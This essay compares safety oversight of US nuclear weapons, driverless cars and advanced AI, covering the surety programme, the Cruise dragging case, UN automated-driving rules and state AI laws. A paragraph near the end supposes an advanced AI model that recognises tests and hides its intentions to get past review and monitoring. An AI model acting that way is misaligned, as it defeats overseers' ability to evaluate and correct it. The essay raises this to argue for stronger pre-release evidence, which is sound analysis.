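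American officials use the word "surety" for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together. The current policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), has four standards. They require measures to prevent:

- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned
- deliberate arming, launch or release without a proper order
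- inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
- unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised launch of a weapon

"Prevent" here means making an event as unlikely as possible, without guaranteeing that it won't happen. A launch that the president ordered in response to a false warning would meet all four standards, because a competent authority had directed it. The programme therefore covers accidental and unauthorised launches, but not launches ordered by mistake.

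The last standard used to require only adequate security. The Pentagon rewrote it in December 2024 because the weapons replacing Cold War ones rely more on digital technology. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* said the standards "have not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". The new wording takes effect only when the Pentagon and the armed services reissue their detailed rules. The main set, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), had the old wording in its 2021 revision.

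Under the manual, the service that uses a weapon convenes a group to study its safety. Members come from the armed services, Strategic Command, a Pentagon technical agency and, by agreement, the Energy Department, which designs and builds the warheads. Nobody directly responsible for designing or producing the weapon system may be a member. Groups meet at several points in a weapon's life:

- before full-scale engineering, while the design is still cheap to change
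- before the weapon enters service, to draft its safety rules
- in its second year of service, and at least every five years after that
- after an accident or a significant change, if officials think a special study necessary

The members watch crews at work, usually with training weapons, and read accident and inspection reports. They also review two analyses of the launch system, one of inadvertent launch and one of unauthorised launch. These need different reasoning because two unrelated faults rarely happen together, but a saboteur can cause both on purpose.

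A review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile shows why the second analysis matters. It found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. The National Security Archive (2022) recounts that Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Navy's proposed remedy too weak. Carl Walske agreed, and the Navy had to change equipment and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars. Shay could press the objection because he did not work for the Navy.

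An under secretary of defense approves the finished safety rules. A military service may add stricter rules but cannot change the approved ones on its own. Service teams inspect every unit that stores, maintains or moves nuclear weapons, normally at least once every 24 months, and must notify a senior Pentagon official within 24 hours if a unit fails. Staff with access to information on how someone could detonate a weapon without authorisation may not serve on a two-person team with physical access to one, so that nobody has both the knowledge and the opportunity.

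The service decides which of a study group's findings to accept, though the group's report must include minority opinions and the chair can recommend halting operations at once. A group can also draft rules that keep a weapon in use despite a known vulnerability.

The Energy Department's rules for work on the weapons it holds are stricter in one respect. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), approved on 5 August, requires two independent safeguards against every credible chain of events that could end in an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the conventional explosive. An operation without the second safeguard needs an under secretary's approval. Under the order, staff should remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should use engineered safeguards, preferably passive ones, and rely on procedures only where engineering will not work.

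### How independent were the reviewers?

*Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) calls the weapon safety department that Sandia set up in 1968 an independent safety organisation. The department had a different director from the teams that developed weapons, but both answered to the same vice president. Stevens, who ran the department, writes that none of its groups had the job of assessing or certifying whether a weapon was safe, which remained the responsibility of the project engineers and their managers. Some senior managers reportedly thought of the department as Sandia's conscience or police force, but Stevens says he never gave his staff either role.

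The department's main task was to invent better safeguards. Stevens recalls a bargain, perhaps never made explicit, that it would improve safety by orders of magnitude within two years or disband. With about half a dozen technical staff, it developed the strong and weak links. But it had no authority to take older weapons out of service, which is one reason the refits took so long.

Stevens also distrusted the evidence that reviewers received. Military contractors claimed probabilities as low as 1 in 100 billion for events nobody could have had data on. Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's California site agreed not to put probabilities in their own safety analyses, although the Walske limits are themselves probabilities.

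In 1990 an outside panel, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell for the House Armed Services Committee, found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after officials knew about them. It also found a conflict of interest in the study groups, because the service that used the weapon always supplied the chair and most members usually reported to that service. At the Energy Department, the senior post in charge of weapon safety had been vacant or filled only temporarily for more than three years.

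The panel proposed "red teams" to search each weapon for overlooked dangers. Both departments would supply members, nobody from the weapon's development team could join, and the teams could take unresolved disputes as far as the two cabinet secretaries. The panel also wanted a weapon's supporters to have to show that it was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. Under the current manual, the service that uses the weapon still convenes each study and chooses the chair, so part of the conflict of interest remains.

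### One owner, one customer and a great deal of secrecy

The programme depends on the government's unusual position as owner of every weapon, employer of the crews and only customer. The government can therefore reject a design or change a procedure at every base without going to court. It can also pay for duplication. The Drell panel wanted to keep two competing design laboratories partly so that each could check the other's work, an expense few private firms would accept. But a laboratory with only one customer has a reason not to criticise that customer.

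Some secrecy is necessary, since a list of a weapon's weaknesses would help a thief, but secrecy also kept information from people who could have fixed them. Bob Peurifoy, who led Sandia's campaign for safer weapons, later said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the reports. Stevens wrote his history of weapon safety so that government specialists could read it widely, but the Energy Department raised its classification. The National Security Archive asked for it in 2014 and published a censored copy in 2022.

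In the 1980s senior officials in the Defense and Energy departments evaded questions about the warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. The National Security Archive credits outsiders with ending the evasion. Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress, and the Washington Post reported the problem. By the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. Formal safety reviews had been running throughout, but they did not ensure that anyone acted on bad news.

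### Cars that their makers certify

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard covers how well software drives. A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. Since 2021 companies have also had to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The main federal checks therefore come after the cars are on the road. In early 2026 a House committee considered a draft law, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require companies to prepare safety cases.

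California also requires approval in advance. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department can suspend or restrict a permit immediately, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, showed how much that power depends on what the operator discloses. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally the safe response after a crash, dragging her about 20 feet.

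Cruise met with the Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video. The department later said that the part it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the playback. They found that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

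The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Until then the cars kept carrying passengers with software that could have repeated the mistake. Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in federal and state penalties and admitted filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Losing the permits evidently hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

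Approval in advance would not have solved this problem. American aviation officials approved the Boeing 737 MAX before it carried passengers, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the officials about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. Regulators need data that does not depend on the company's account, such as recordings taken directly from the vehicle.

### Safety cases and the new UN rules

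In Europe an official authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. The European Union extended this to fully driverless vehicles in 2022, at first for no more than 1,500 cars of each type a year. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations on automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety, show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on them after deployment. The cars must also drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data for officials to examine.

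The rules come in two versions because countries certify cars differently. Under UN Regulation 185, an authority approves each vehicle type, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise its approval. The other version, a global technical regulation, lets countries write the requirements into their own law and keep self-certification by manufacturers, as the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. The United States supported the rules, but voting for a global technical regulation only obliges a country to put it through its own rulemaking, which may end in rejection.

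Regulation 185 is more likely to take effect in early 2027 than about a month after adoption, when UN News expected the rules to take effect. Regulations of that kind normally take effect about six months after the UN notifies its members.

No list of tests could cover every street, so the rules depend heavily on the safety case. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the adopted text in similar terms.

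Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must describe the hazards they have identified and argue that they have controlled them. This approach suits complicated systems because the company knows its system best and the regulator can challenge the weakest step in the company's argument.

A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company only if somebody independent tries to refute it, as the Drell panel's red teams would have done. The FIA,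 a motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### Software and advanced AI

Most software can be released without official approval. No official had to approve the CrowdStrike file that crashed 8.5 million computers. Regulators approve software mainly when it is part of something they already approve, such as an aircraft or a pacemaker. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will set security requirements for most products with digital parts from December 2027, but most manufacturers will assess their own products.

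American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law requires approval before release. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

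Protecting whistleblowers is a sensible response to the problem Cruise exposed, because when more than 100 employees know something the regulator does not, only one of them needs to feel safe enough to report it.

Illinois has gone further with a law that will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first state requirement of its kind, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Federal officials have relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose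 their auditors before those standards are settled.

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest like the one in the nuclear study groups. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors have no equivalent board. An audit that checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework also does not show whether the framework is good enough.

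| | Who must approve | When | Evidence | Who can stop operation | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Service certifies; under secretary approves safety rules | Before service | Design analysis, tests, observed operations | Service or Pentagon leaders | Standards, but few findings |
| Driverless cars, US federal | Nobody outside the company | Company certifies before sale | Company's own tests | NHTSA, through recalls | Recalls and many crash reports |
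| Driverless cars, California | Motor vehicles department; utilities commission for paid rides | Before testing and service | Company's application and test record | Either agency, through its permits | Permits and crash reports |
| Driverless cars, UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Before sale | Audited safety management, safety case, tests | Approval authority | Rules and approvals; much evidence is confidential |
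| Most software | Nobody | No approval needed | Company's own tests | Usually only the company | Mostly what the company discloses |
| Advanced AI, US states | Nobody outside the company | No approval needed | Published framework; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Usually only the company | Frameworks, but few incident details |

### Approve first, or watch and learn?

Requiring approval in advance gives the regulator leverage, because a company that needs a permit has a strong reason to answer questions. Once the product is in use, customers depend on it, withdrawing it is expensive, and the regulator may have to prove that it is dangerous. Similarly, nuclear weapons already in the stockpile were much harder to improve than those still being designed.

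Monitoring a product in use provides evidence that no reviewer could have before release. For example, Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes was discovered on real roads. Approval also delays good products, and it delays repairs too if every change needs a fresh approval.

The choice between them depends largely on how much harm a faulty product would do before anyone stopped it. Suppose a new driving system would save 50 lives a year if it works, but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault. A review would take a year and catch 80% of such faults.

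- expected lives lost by waiting: 0.95 × 50 ≈ 48
- chance that the review catches a fault: 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%
- deaths at which the review breaks even: 48 ÷ 0.04 = 1,200

The review is worthwhile only if a faulty system would kill more than about 1,200 people before anyone stopped it. A fleet of a few thousand taxis would almost certainly kill far fewer, because investigators could examine the first crashes and the state could take the fleet off the road. The same software on twenty million private cars might kill more than that if a fault affected them all within hours.

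An advanced AI model that recognises tests and hides its intentions could get past both the review and the monitoring. If the review caught only a tenth of the faults, the threshold in the example would rise to about 9,600 deaths. The higher threshold would not make monitoring safe, so developers need better evidence before release and a first release small enough that a missed fault cannot do much harm.

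Regulators can combine the two methods by approving limited use and widening it as evidence comes in. California already requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and full deployment. The nuclear programme re-examines a weapon in its second year of service, when the crews have had time to find problems that the designers missed. A regulator could go further and issue permits that cover a fixed number of cars and expire unless the company renews its safety case with data from the road. The company would have to prove its case again before it could expand its fleet, and officials could refuse permission without waiting for a disaster.
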